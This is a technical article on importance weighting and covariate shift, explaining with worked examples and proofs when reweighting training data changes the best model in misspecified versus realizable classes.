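# When reweighting training data changes what a limited-capacity model learns

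## Reweighting, minimizers and what a model can represent

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others, either by multiplying the penalty for errors on them or by showing them to the model more often. When a single model can be best on every input at once, it stays the best whatever the weights, and reweighting changes only how fast the model learns. Practitioners often say this is true in general, but it can fail when the model is too limited to get everything right, because the weights then help decide where the errors go.

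### Loss, risk and the model class

A supervised learner receives pairs of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$, and looks for a function $f$ that makes $f(x)$ close to $y$. The *loss* is the penalty on one example. A common choice is the squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$. The *risk* is the average loss over a given distribution of examples. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) note in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that computing the true risk of a diagnostic rule would require having seen all possible patients. Training therefore minimizes the *empirical risk*, the average loss over the examples in hand. For any fixed model, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample grows, provided the sample comes from the distribution over which the true risk is defined.

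The *model class* is the set of all input-output functions that an architecture can represent. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. Each rule predicts that a papaya is tasty exactly when its colour and softness fall inside a certain rectangle. Each rectangle is one model, and the class is the set of all such rectangles. The *minimizer* is the model in the class with the lowest risk. Since risk depends on a distribution, the minimizer may depend on it too, and the best rectangle for one island's papayas need not be the best for another's. The *intended minimizer* is the minimizer for the distribution the designer cares about.

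*Capacity* is how much a model can represent. Too few parameters, a rigid architecture or a missing input can limit it. For example, a model that can represent only rectangles cannot fit a ring. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes expressive capacity, which concerns what an architecture could represent, from effective complexity, which concerns the functions a network represents with particular parameters. Expressive capacity matters here because the minimizer is the best function the model can represent, whether or not training finds it.

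A class is *realizable*, or well specified, when it contains the true target function, and *misspecified* when it does not. Authors define the target differently. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David at first require some model in the class to have zero error, then drop the requirement because identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when two papayas of the same colour and softness taste different. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, require only that the class contain the true probability distribution of the outcome given the input. For regression, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, require it to contain the function giving the average outcome at each input. That function is the natural target for squared loss because it minimizes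 the expected loss at each input. Under either of the last two definitions, noise in the outcomes does not by itself make a class misspecified. For example, a forecaster who gives the correct chance of rain every day will still incur some loss every day.

### Two procedures, one objective

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give a simple set-up for comparing the two ways of reweighting. A population has two groups, with shares $a_1$ and $a_2$. A model with parameters $\theta$ has loss $V_1(\theta)$ on members of group 1 and $V_2(\theta)$ on members of group 2. The data contain the groups in the wrong shares, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Multiplying each example's loss by $a_i/f_i$ gives

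$$f_1\frac{a_1}{f_1}V_1(\theta) + f_2\frac{a_2}{f_2}V_2(\theta) = a_1V_1(\theta) + a_2V_2(\theta).$$

Sampling the groups in shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives the same right-hand side. In general, sampling an example $w$ times as often has the same effect on the expected objective as multiplying its loss by $w$, up to a constant factor that does not change the minimizer.

Reweighting and resampling also have the same expected gradient and the same best model, but their gradients differ in variance, which can lead an optimizer to different models. In one experiment, An and colleagues let group 2 make up 60% of the population and 10% of the data, so each of its examples had a weight of 6. The objective had two low points, at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, with the second lower. They trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each random draw, at a learning rate of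 0.5. Under reweighting, a step on a group 2 example near $\theta = 1$ multiplies the distance to the low point by −2, so a run that started at 1.1 overshot by more each time and ended at −1. Under resampling, the same step halves the distance, and a run that started at 2.0 settled close to 1.

### Correction weights and emphasis weights

Suppose that the training inputs have density $p(x)$, while the designer cares about inputs with density $q(x)$. Suppose also that the right answer for each input, or more generally the distribution of outcomes given the input, is the same in both. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The *correction weight* of an input is the ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, so that inputs which are rarer in training than in use count for more. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show step by step why this works. Write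 $\ell$ for the loss of some model $f$:

$$E_p[w\,\ell] = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = E_q[\ell].$$

The density $p(x)$ cancels, leaving the target risk. The weighted training risk therefore equals the target risk for every model in the class, so the two have the same minimizer. Because the derivation assumes nothing about the class, correction weights recover the intended minimizer with unlimited data, whether or not the class is realizable.

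Reweighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the data. Dockès and colleagues point out that if a designer wants to predict heart failure in the general population but has records only for men, no weighting can correct the sex distribution. The density ratio used for the weights is also usually unknown, and estimating it introduces errors.

Even the exact ratio may be a poor choice for a small sample, where a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) points out more generally that the best weights for a finite sample typically differ from the density ratio. Kimura and Hino describe one remedy, raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which accepts some bias in exchange for stability. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead computes the ratio on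 a reduced representation of the input, and proves that under certain conditions this lowers the expected target risk in large samples, even for a misspecified class. All these methods aim to estimate the intended minimizer better, without changing which model it is.

*Emphasis weights* are instead meant to make some examples count for more than they do in the target distribution. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) mentions a reinforcement learning system that replays stored experiences more often when its value estimates for them were further off. Its designers chose those weights by rule of thumb rather than deriving them from a density ratio.

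Still, any positive weights $w(x)$ with a finite average are correction weights for *some* distribution, namely the one with density

$$q_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{E_p[w]}.$$

A designer who applies emphasis weights is in effect training for $q_w$. This does harm when the minimizer for $q_w$ differs from the minimizer for $q$.

### The exact claim

Suppose the model class, the loss, the target distribution $q$ over inputs and the distribution of outcomes for each input are fixed. Stated precisely, the common claim about reweighting is that for every positive weight function $w(x)$, the model in the class that minimizes $E_q[w(x)\,\ell]$ also minimizes $E_q[\ell]$.

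The weights must be positive, because if an input has zero weight, the loss places no constraint on the model's prediction there. They must also depend only on the inputs. If an input has outcome 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, tripling the weight of every example with outcome 1 moves the best prediction under squared loss from 0.5 to 0.75, however flexible the model is. The claim is only about the minimizer, which a perfect optimizer would find with unlimited data. Weights still affect the speed of learning and the noise in a finite sample.

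Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) come closest to treating the claim formally, in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They study kernel ridge regression, whose model class can range from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on one choice by the designer. As the sample grows, the fitted model converges to the function in the class closest to the true one, where the weights determine how closeness is measured. If the class contains the true function, the model converges to it under any weighting, and the claim holds. Otherwise, different weights may lead to different limits. The result extends one that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000 for models with a fixed number of parameters.

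The dispute is largely about which case real models fall into. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to make most settings approximately well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity brings a model closer to the realizable case, but point out that flexible classes can also be misspecified, for instance when every function in the class is smooth and the true function has jumps. Byrd and Lipton's experiments complicate the question, because the effect of weights faded during training in networks that could fit all their training data.

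### One number or two

The smallest example has two situations, A and B. The right answer is 0 in A and 1 in B. Let $s$ be B's share of the total weight, and consider a model that can give only one number, $c$, for both situations. Its risk under squared loss is

$$(1-s)\,c^2 + s\,(1-c)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(c - s)$, so the minimizer is $c = s$. If B makes up 10% of the data and every example has the same weight, the minimizer is 0.1. If the designer gives each B example 9 times the weight of each other example, B's share of the total weight rises to 50% and the minimizer becomes 0.5, regardless of how much data is added or how long the model trains.

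Whether the move is an improvement depends on what the designer wants. If B will make up 10% of cases in use, the weight of 9 is emphasis, and it raises the target risk from 0.09 to 0.25. If B will make up half the cases, the same weight is a correction, and it lowers the target risk from 0.41 to 0.25. These results are the same whether the model can give only one number because it has too few parameters or because it lacks the input that would tell A from B.

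Now suppose the model has a separate number for each situation, $a$ for A and $b$ for B. The risk becomes $(1-s)\,a^2 + s\,(1-b)^2$. Both terms are zero at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and this is the only minimizer for any share $s$ strictly between 0 and 1. The same holds for realizable classes in general. Under ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, each step removes 10% of $b$'s remaining distance to 1 when B has a 10% share, and 50% when B has a 50% share. So the common statement that weights change how fast a model learns but not what it ends up learning is exactly right for this model.

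Dockès and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. They predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers. They trained models on 90,000 people, tested them on 9,000, and varied the ages in the two groups. When the ages differed, correction weights helped a linear model but hurt gradient boosting, a much more flexible method. The researchers argue that a flexible model already captures the pattern for both young and old people, so the weights only add variance.

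### Why people reweight

Training data often come from the wrong population. For example, elderly people are less likely to take part in clinical studies, though they may be most of a hospital's patients. Dockès and colleagues also describe a 2017 competition to predict from CT scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Reweighting could adjust the mix of ages among those smokers but could not make up for the lack of data on non-smokers.

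Another reason to reweight is that some important cases are rare, and An and colleagues list fraud, rare diseases and natural disasters. If B occurs once in a hundred cases, a model that always answers 0 has a risk of only 0.01, which looks excellent unless B is the case that matters. Designers who worry about catastrophic behaviour in AI systems likewise add training episodes in which such behaviour is most likely. Weights for rare cases are usually emphasis weights, chosen because the plain average seems to undervalue some errors.

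Training data may also contain groups of people in uneven numbers. A model trained on it tends to do well on the larger groups by doing worse on the smaller ones. Dockès and colleagues cite systems for reading chest X-rays that were unreliable for one sex because the training data contained too many patients of the other. A designer might weight the groups by their shares of the population, which is a correction, or weight them equally regardless of size, which is emphasis unless the groups are equal in size in the target distribution.

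Finally, labels can be expensive. When a specialist must label each scan, it makes sense to let the learner select which scans to label, a practice known as *active learning*. The selected scans follow a different distribution from the whole collection, and weights can correct for the difference. If the learner selects scans at random with known probabilities, the designer can compute these weights exactly, which is seldom possible with data that somebody else collected.

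## When reweighting leaves the best model unchanged

The model with a separate number for each situation kept the same minimizer under any weights because improving its answer in B never required a worse answer in A. The general proof uses the same fact by comparing models one input at a time, since a positive weight doesn't change which model has the lower loss at a single input.

### The proof

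Write $r_f(x) = E[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x]$ for the expected loss of model $f$ at input $x$, averaged over the outcomes that can follow $x$. Suppose the class contains a model $f^*$ that is at least as good as every other model at every input, so that $r_{f^*}(x) \le r_f(x)$ for all $f$ and $x$. Multiplying both sides by $w(x)q(x)$ preserves the inequality, and so does adding up over the inputs:

$$E_q[w\,\ell_{f^*}] = \int w(x)\,r_{f^*}(x)\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; \int w(x)\,r_f(x)\,q(x)\,dx = E_q[w\,\ell_f].$$

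So $f^*$ minimizes the weighted risk for any weights, including equal weights, which give the target risk. If the weights are positive, any other minimizer of the weighted risk must have the same expected loss as $f^*$ at every input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. It then has the same target risk as $f^*$, so every minimizer of the weighted risk also minimizes the target risk.

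A realizable class contains a model like $f^*$ if the loss is suitable. For squared loss, let $m(x)$ be the average outcome at $x$. Then

$$r_f(x) = \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) + (f(x)-m(x))^2.$$

No model can reduce the first term, which is noise, and the second is zero when $f(x) = m(x)$. Kato and colleagues therefore need to assume only that the class contains the average outcome $m(x)$. Feng and Tian (2024) give the matching argument for log loss in *Lecture 3*. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At any input, a model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far apart they are and is never negative. The true distribution is therefore best at every input, however often each input occurs.

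### A shared minimizer is enough

The proof needs only a model that no other model in the class beats at any input. Such a *shared minimizer* can exist even in a misspecified class. For example, two laboratories measure a quantity whose true value is 5. Laboratory A's readings are 4 or 6 with equal chance, and laboratory B's are 0 or 10. If a model must predict the same number $c$ for both, and $s$ is B's share of the total weight, the risk under squared loss is

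$$(1-s)\,[1+(c-5)^2] + s\,[25+(c-5)^2] = 1 + 24s + (c-5)^2.$$

The weights change the size of the risk, but the minimizer is 5 for any $s$. A model that describes all the readings with one bell curve of fixed width has the wrong distribution for both laboratories, but it still gives the best number, 5.

One model can minimize the loss in every situation even when the class does not contain the right average. If a model cannot output a number above 100, and the right answers in two situations are 110 and 130, then 100 is the best available answer in both, so reweighting the situations does not change which model is best.

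The condition must hold for everything the model has to predict. Suppose the model of the laboratories must also predict a single variance for all the readings. If it predicts a bell curve and is scored by log loss, the best variance is $(1-s)\cdot 1 + s\cdot 25$, which is 3.4 when B has 10% of the weight and 13 when B has half. Reweighting therefore changes the best variance, even though the best prediction for the reading is still 5.

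The claim holds for every positive weight function only if there is a shared minimizer. Suppose $f$ is the only minimizer of the target risk, but another model $g$ has lower expected loss on some set of inputs that occurs with positive probability. Giving that set enough weight makes $g$'s advantage there exceed its disadvantage everywhere else, so $f$ no longer minimizes the weighted risk.

The minimizers can still coincide by chance under particular weights. If three equally common situations have right answers 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that can output only one number does best with 0.5. Doubling the weight of the first and last situations leaves the minimizer at 0.5, but doubling only the last moves it to 0.625.

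### Inputs with zero weight

If some inputs have zero weight, other models may tie with a shared minimizer, and training may end at any of them. Shai Ben-David gives an extreme case in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer, 0 or 1, depends on the hundredth decimal digit. All the training inputs have answer 1, and all the inputs the model is later used on have answer 0. A model that always answers 1 makes no errors in training but is wrong every time it is used. This is still covariate shift, because the rule linking inputs to answers doesn't change.

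How much a gap in the training inputs matters depends on the model class. If the true function is a straight line and the class contains only straight lines, noiseless labels at two different inputs determine the line everywhere, including where there is no training data. Ben-David argues that assuming covariate shift barely constrains a problem unless one also restricts how labels can depend on inputs, for example by assuming that some linear function fits the labels well.

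Very small weights can also be a problem. For kernel ridge regression, the error bound of Gogolashvili and colleagues contains a factor $\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ can be the largest ratio of the target density to the density that the weights imply. This ratio is large when the weights almost ignore a region where people will use the model. The minimizer is still the same in a realizable class, but the finite-sample guarantee becomes much weaker.

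### Weights that depend on the answer

The proof also fails if the weights depend on the outcome, because they then change the expected loss at each input instead of merely multiplying it. Let an input have outcome 1 with probability $p$ and outcome 0 otherwise, and let every example with outcome 1 count $k$ times. Under squared loss or log loss, the best prediction becomes

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

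With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 9$, this is $0.9/(0.9+0.9) = 0.5$. A perfect model trained with these weights predicts that half of such cases will be positive, although only one in ten will be. More capacity or more data cannot fix this, because 0.5 is the correct prediction for the weighted data. Discarding eight of every nine examples with outcome 0 would have the same effect.

The weights multiply the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $k$, so a designer who remembers the weights can easily recover the true probability by dividing the predicted odds by $k$. The weighted output may even be what the designer wants. With $k = 9$, it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the true probability exceeds 0.1, which is the right threshold for raising an alarm if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the output misleads anyone who reads it as the true probability. Without noise, the problem disappears, because $p$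 is then 0 or 1 and the formula leaves both unchanged.

Weights that depend on an input hidden from the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a disease is more common among old people than among young people with the same scan, and the model receives only the scan. Giving old patients more weight raises the proportion of sick people among those with a given scan, which raises the best prediction for that scan. Lars Kai Hansen observes, in the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that a change in the data can be covariate shift for a complex model but a more general change for a simpler one.

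### The loss and the training procedure

The true answer must also minimize the loss. Suppose a designer wants to predict the average outcome in two situations. In A the outcome is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, and in B it is always 1. The average is 1 in both, so a model limited to one number can be exactly right, and 1 minimizes squared loss under any weights. Absolute loss, $|y - c|$, is minimized by the median, which is 0 in A and 1 in B, so no single number minimizes it in both situations. The best number is 0 if B's share of the weight is below 4/9 and 1 if it is above, even though the model class contains the function the designer wants.

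Reweighting leaves the learned model unchanged only if training also reaches the minimum. In the two-number model, with the same learning rate as before, five steps take $b$ from 0 to 0.41 if B has 10% of the weight, and to 0.97 if B has half.

A penalty on large parameters, which designers often add to prevent overfitting, creates a difference between weightings that longer training does not remove. If the penalty is $\lambda b^2$, the best value of $b$ is $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.5 when B has 10% of the weight and 0.83 when B has half. The weights matter here even though the model class contains the right answer, because the penalty pulls $b$ below the right value, and pulls it further when B has less weight. Gogolashvili and colleagues avoid this in the limit by letting the penalty shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

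### The best method with limited data

With limited data, two weightings that share a minimizer can still produce different models, and one may get closer to that minimizer on average. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave the classic answer for maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable and so minimizes the average log loss. He compared different weights and found that, as the sample grows, equal weights give the lowest expected loss on the target population if the model is right, while correction weights are best if it is wrong. For moderate samples, the best weights can lie between these two, and he derived a criterion for choosing them from the data.

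Kanamori and Shimodaira later tested the criterion in simulations of active learning, described in the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. They fitted a quadratic curve to 100 examples from a true curve with an added cubic term, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the criterion to choose the power to which they raised the correction weights. When the cubic term was small, the chosen power was near 0, which makes the weights almost equal, and it approached 1 as the term grew.

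Shimodaira's proof left open whether equal weights are also best in finite samples, and whether some quite different method could do better. Ge and colleagues settled both questions for a broad set of models with a fixed number of parameters. They measured the *excess risk*, which is the target risk of the fitted model minus that of the best model. Once the sample size $n$ passes a certain threshold, unweighted maximum likelihood has, with high probability, an excess risk of at most a constant times

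$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the training and target distributions, which describe how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. When $I_S$ is small in some direction, the training data determine the parameters poorly in that direction. When $I_T$ is large in the same direction, such errors are costly in use. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the damage over all directions.

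Ge and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, some true parameters in the region considered give an expected excess risk of at least $1/50$ of the expression above. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, even compared with methods that use the target inputs.

The upper bound requires a model class that contains the true distribution. It also requires that the slope and curvature of the training loss stay close to their expected values, that the loss has a bounded third derivative, and that it has only one local minimum. The lower bound requires that the information matrices are invertible and vary smoothly with the parameters, and that the excess risk is convex. The result does not require a bounded density ratio, so target inputs may be arbitrarily rarer in training than in use.

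Ge and colleagues relaxed the single-minimum condition in one example, phase retrieval, where the outcome depends on the square of a linear function. Reversing the sign of all the parameters leaves the predictions unchanged, so there are two equally good minima. A similar bound still holds. But large neural networks generally have many minima that differ by more than a sign, so the theorem gives only indirect support to Ge and colleagues' view that reweighting is unnecessary for large modern models.

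Reweighting can sometimes help even very flexible models. Ge and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression when the model class contains the true function. Unweighted training with a well-chosen penalty was optimal when the density ratio was bounded. When the ratio was unbounded but had a finite second moment, a version with truncated weights was optimal, and unweighted training could be provably worse. The penalty plausibly explains why weighting can matter here, because it prevents a flexible model from using all its capacity on a finite sample.

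### What the weights cost

If equal weights are best when the model is right, uneven weights must waste data. The usual measure of the waste is the *effective sample size*, which *FOSSIL* (2025) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If $n$ independent readings have the same variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. This equals $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance of a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ readings. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) notes that any uneven weighting makes $n_{\text{eff}}$ smaller than $n$.

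Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, 90 from group A with weight 1 and 10 from group B with weight 9. The weights add up to 180 and their squares to 900, so the effective sample size is $180^2/900 = 36$. If both groups have the same right answer and the same noise, the weighted average estimates the same quantity as the plain average but with 2.8 times the variance, the same increase that would come from discarding 64 examples.

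The loss can be far larger when the weights are very uneven. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) connects this loss to the average squared weight. For correction weights, which average 1, the effective share of a large sample is 1 divided by the average squared weight.

One of Ge and colleagues' examples lets us compare the accuracy lost to weighting with the accuracy lost to the shift itself. A linear model has ten inputs, which in training are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target distribution, their mean vector is shifted by a distance of 2. The trace in the error bound is then 14, against 10 without any shift, so unweighted training needs about 40% more data than it would if the training inputs came from the target distribution. Correction weights have an average square of $e^4 \approx 55$, which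 reduces 10,000 examples to an effective 183. Extending the calculation to the weighted fit gives about 677 in place of 14 in large samples. Weighted training would therefore need about 48 times as much data as unweighted training for the same accuracy, although both converge to the same model.

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) found the same drawback on real data, in a test for anomalies rather than in training. On one dataset, correction weights let a few examples dominate, and the test lost much of its power to detect anomalies. Leaving out the weights was not safe either, because one of the unweighted tests broke its guarantee on false alarms.

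Uneven weights can be useful in a realizable class when some examples are noisier than others. Suppose the two laboratories from earlier supply 50 readings each. The plain average has a variance of 0.13. Dividing the weight of each B reading by 25, the ratio of B's variance to A's, lowers that to 0.019. The effective sample size drops from 100 to 54 even though the average is more precise, because the formula assumes equal noise. This result is consistent with Shimodaira and with Ge and colleagues, since a correct likelihood includes the noise levels and already gives noisier readings less influence. It also fits the advice of Gogolashvili and colleagues for the realizable case, which is to choose weights that keep the variance low, whether or not they match the density ratio.

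A designer seldom knows in advance that a class is realizable, and may have to compare several to find one that is. Masashi Sugiyama points out, in the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that some of the candidates will be misspecified, and that the usual estimates of their error are biased under covariate shift. The designer then needs correction weights to choose the class, even if the final model is trained without them. In the same book, Arthur Gretton reports that when he and his colleagues had plenty of data and chose their models carefully, weighting made little difference and did not always help. It helped more when they had reasons to use a simpler model than they would have chosen from the data alone, such as making it easier to interpret.

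The usual compromise is to choose a single power for the correction weights, but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that this ignores uncertainty about how much correction is right. The best amount depends on the noise, the size of the shift and how wrong the model is, none of which the designer knows. Looking back on his result, Shimodaira agreed that one should forget about covariate shift when the model is right. But in molecular evolution, the field he had moved to, he found that the models were always considerably wrong, because DNA data were accumulating faster than researchers could improve the models.

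## How the best model shifts when no model in the class is right

When no model in the class is best at every input, the model that minimizes the weighted loss trades off error at some inputs against error at others, and the weights determine that tradeoff. A straight line fitted to a curve shows how changing the weights shifts the best fit and where the error increases as a result.

### A line fitted to a parabola

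Let the true function be $y = x^2$, without noise, and let the model be a line $a + bx$ under squared loss. The inputs spread evenly within the interval $[0,1]$ and evenly within $[1,2]$, and $s$ is the share of the total weight on the upper interval. Setting the derivatives of the risk to zero gives the slope

$$b = \frac{1 + 26s - 24s^2}{1 + 12s - 12s^2}.$$

The intercept is whatever makes the line's weighted average equal the curve's. The errors below are mean squared errors.

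| Weight on $[1,2]$ | Best line | Error on $[0,1]$ | Error on $[1,2]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.615x - 0.436$ | 0.039 | 0.285 |
| 50% | $2x - 0.667$ | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 90% | $2.385x - 1.205$ | 0.285 | 0.039 |

A line fitted to the lower interval alone would have slope 1, and one fitted to the upper interval alone would have slope 3. Each would have an error of only 0.006 on its own interval. Most of the error in the table therefore comes from fitting both intervals with one slope, and the weights determine which interval it falls on.

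Suppose that 10% of the training data but 90% of the cases in use fall in the upper interval. Unweighted training gives the first line, whose target risk is $0.1 \times 0.039 + 0.9 \times 0.285 = 0.260$. Training with the correction weights, 9 for the upper interval and 1/9 for the lower, gives the last line, whose target risk is 0.063. More data from the same source would not bring the unweighted line closer to the intended one.

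Adding a squared term to the model removes the conflict. The class then contains $y = x^2$, which has zero error on both intervals, so it is the minimizer under all three weightings.

### The closest member of a wrong class

Halbert White gave the general result for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Even if the class does not contain the true distribution of the outcomes, the fitted parameters converge, as the sample grows, to those of the member with the lowest expected log loss, provided that this member is unique and some regularity conditions hold. The same member has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

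For a model $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ that predicts outcomes from inputs, this divergence is an average over inputs:

$$D(\theta) = \int q(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\,dx.$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the true distribution of the outcome at $x$, and $q$ is the density of the inputs after any weighting. If no $\theta$ makes the model right, $q$ determines how much the misfit at each input counts. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around $f_\theta(x)$, the divergence at each input is a constant times the squared distance between $f_\theta(x)$ and the true average, plus a term that does not depend on $\theta$, so the closest model is the least-squares one, as in the example. Which line is closest to the parabola therefore depends on the distribution of inputs.

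White also described how the fitted parameters vary around their limit. In a large sample of size $n$, their covariance is approximately $A^{-1}BA^{-1}/n$, where $A$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the log loss and $B$ is the average of the gradient times its own transpose. If the model is correct, $A$ and $B$ are equal and the covariance reduces to the inverse Fisher information divided by $n$. A clear gap between $A$ and $B$ is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, and White based a test on this. A cruder check is to fit the model with and without weights, since the two fits should differ only by noise if the model is right.

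### The effect of a single weight

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, or the average loss on a group $i$, and let $w_i$ be its weight. Training minimizes $\sum_j w_j L_j(\theta)$, so at the minimizer the weighted gradients cancel:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla L_j(\theta) = 0.$$

A small change in $w_i$ must move $\theta$ in a way that keeps this equation true. Differentiating it with respect to $w_i$ gives

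$$\nabla L_i(\theta) + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ contains the slope of example $i$'s loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian $H = \sum_j w_j \nabla^2 L_j(\theta)$ contains the second derivatives of the total weighted loss. Extra weight on an example moves the parameters in a direction that lowers its loss, and moves them further along directions in which the total loss curves less.

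Since $H^{-1}$ is invertible, the derivative is zero exactly when $\nabla L_i(\theta) = 0$, meaning that no small change in the parameters would lower the loss on example $i$. For a line under squared loss, the gradient is $-2r_i(1, x_i)$, where $r_i$ is the gap between the outcome and the line. The line fitted with 10% of the weight on the upper interval crosses the parabola at about $x = 0.34$ and $x = 1.27$. Giving an example slightly more weight would move the line unless the example is at one of these two points. Adding the squared term to the model makes every gap zero, so changing the weights has no effect.

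Even when the class contains the true model, a single noisy outcome usually lies off the best curve and has a nonzero gradient, so reweighting that one example shifts the minimizer. But the gradients of the possible outcomes at each input average to zero, so reweighting all outcomes at an input equally leaves the large-sample minimizer unchanged.

Applied to the whole upper interval, the formula gives a derivative of 2.46 for the slope and −1.13 for the intercept when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the upper weight from 0.10 to 0.11 should then raise the slope by about 0.025. The exact change is 0.023, since the formula is a linear approximation. For least squares there is also an exact version for changes of any size, which appears in a proof in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. With inputs $h(x)$, such as $(1, x)$ for a line, and weights $w(x)$,

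$$\theta_w - \theta^* = E[w\,h\,h^\top]^{-1}\,E[w\,h\,b],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the intended minimizer, $\theta_w$ is the minimizer under the weights, $b(x)$ is the error that the intended minimizer makes at $x$, and the averages run over the training inputs. If $b$ is zero everywhere, the shift is zero for all weights.

The sensitivity formula applies only when the loss is smooth, $H$ is invertible, and the minimizer is not held in place by a constraint. The earlier model that could not output more than 100 fails the last condition, because its gradients are nonzero at that limit but it cannot move past it. In a network where many parameter settings give the same function, $H$ is not invertible, and the data weights alone do not determine which of those settings training reaches.

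### How large the shift can be

For kernel ridge regression, Gogolashvili and colleagues turn this into an error bound with two parts. Let $\hat f_v$ be the function fitted to $n$ examples with weights $v$. Let $f_v$ be the closest function in the class under the distribution that the weights imply, and $f_q$ the closest under the target distribution. With high probability,

$$\|\hat f_v - f_q\|_q \;\le\; \sqrt{G}\,C\,n^{-\gamma} + \|f_v - f_q\|_q,$$

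where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the root mean squared difference over target inputs, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The second does not depend on $n$ at all, and disappears only if the weights lead to the intended minimizer. For the unweighted line, with 90% of target cases in the upper interval, the second term is 0.44.

Cortes and colleagues had earlier advised choosing weights that balance closeness to the true density ratio against the average squared weight. Gogolashvili and colleagues find a similar balance when the class is realizable. When it is misspecified, they argue that the designer must also account for the permanent term, which makes stable but wrong weights less attractive.

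The theorem assumes that some function in the class is closest to the true function. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian, give classes that can approximate any function arbitrarily well. If the true function lies outside such a class, no member is closest, because another member is always closer. The theorem therefore excludes a natural case of misspecification, in which the true function has jumps and the kernel is Gaussian. It covers misspecified models with linear and polynomial kernels, a fixed number of random features, or kernels derived from finite-width networks, all of which have limited capacity.

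Even when some model in the class is nearly right at every input, ordinary training can choose one with a much larger error in use. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show this in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function at every input, so its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ under any distribution, and that no input is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training. Even with unlimited data, ordinary training can still choose a model whose target error is arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$.

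The proof uses a class of two models. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $C = 25$, and every case encountered in use comes from a region that holds 4% of the training data. The good model is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.0025 both in training and in use. The bad model is exactly right outside the region and off by slightly less than 0.25 inside it. Its training error is slightly less than $0.04 \times 0.0625 = 0.0025$, so training selects it. In use, its error is about 0.0625, 25 times that of the good model.

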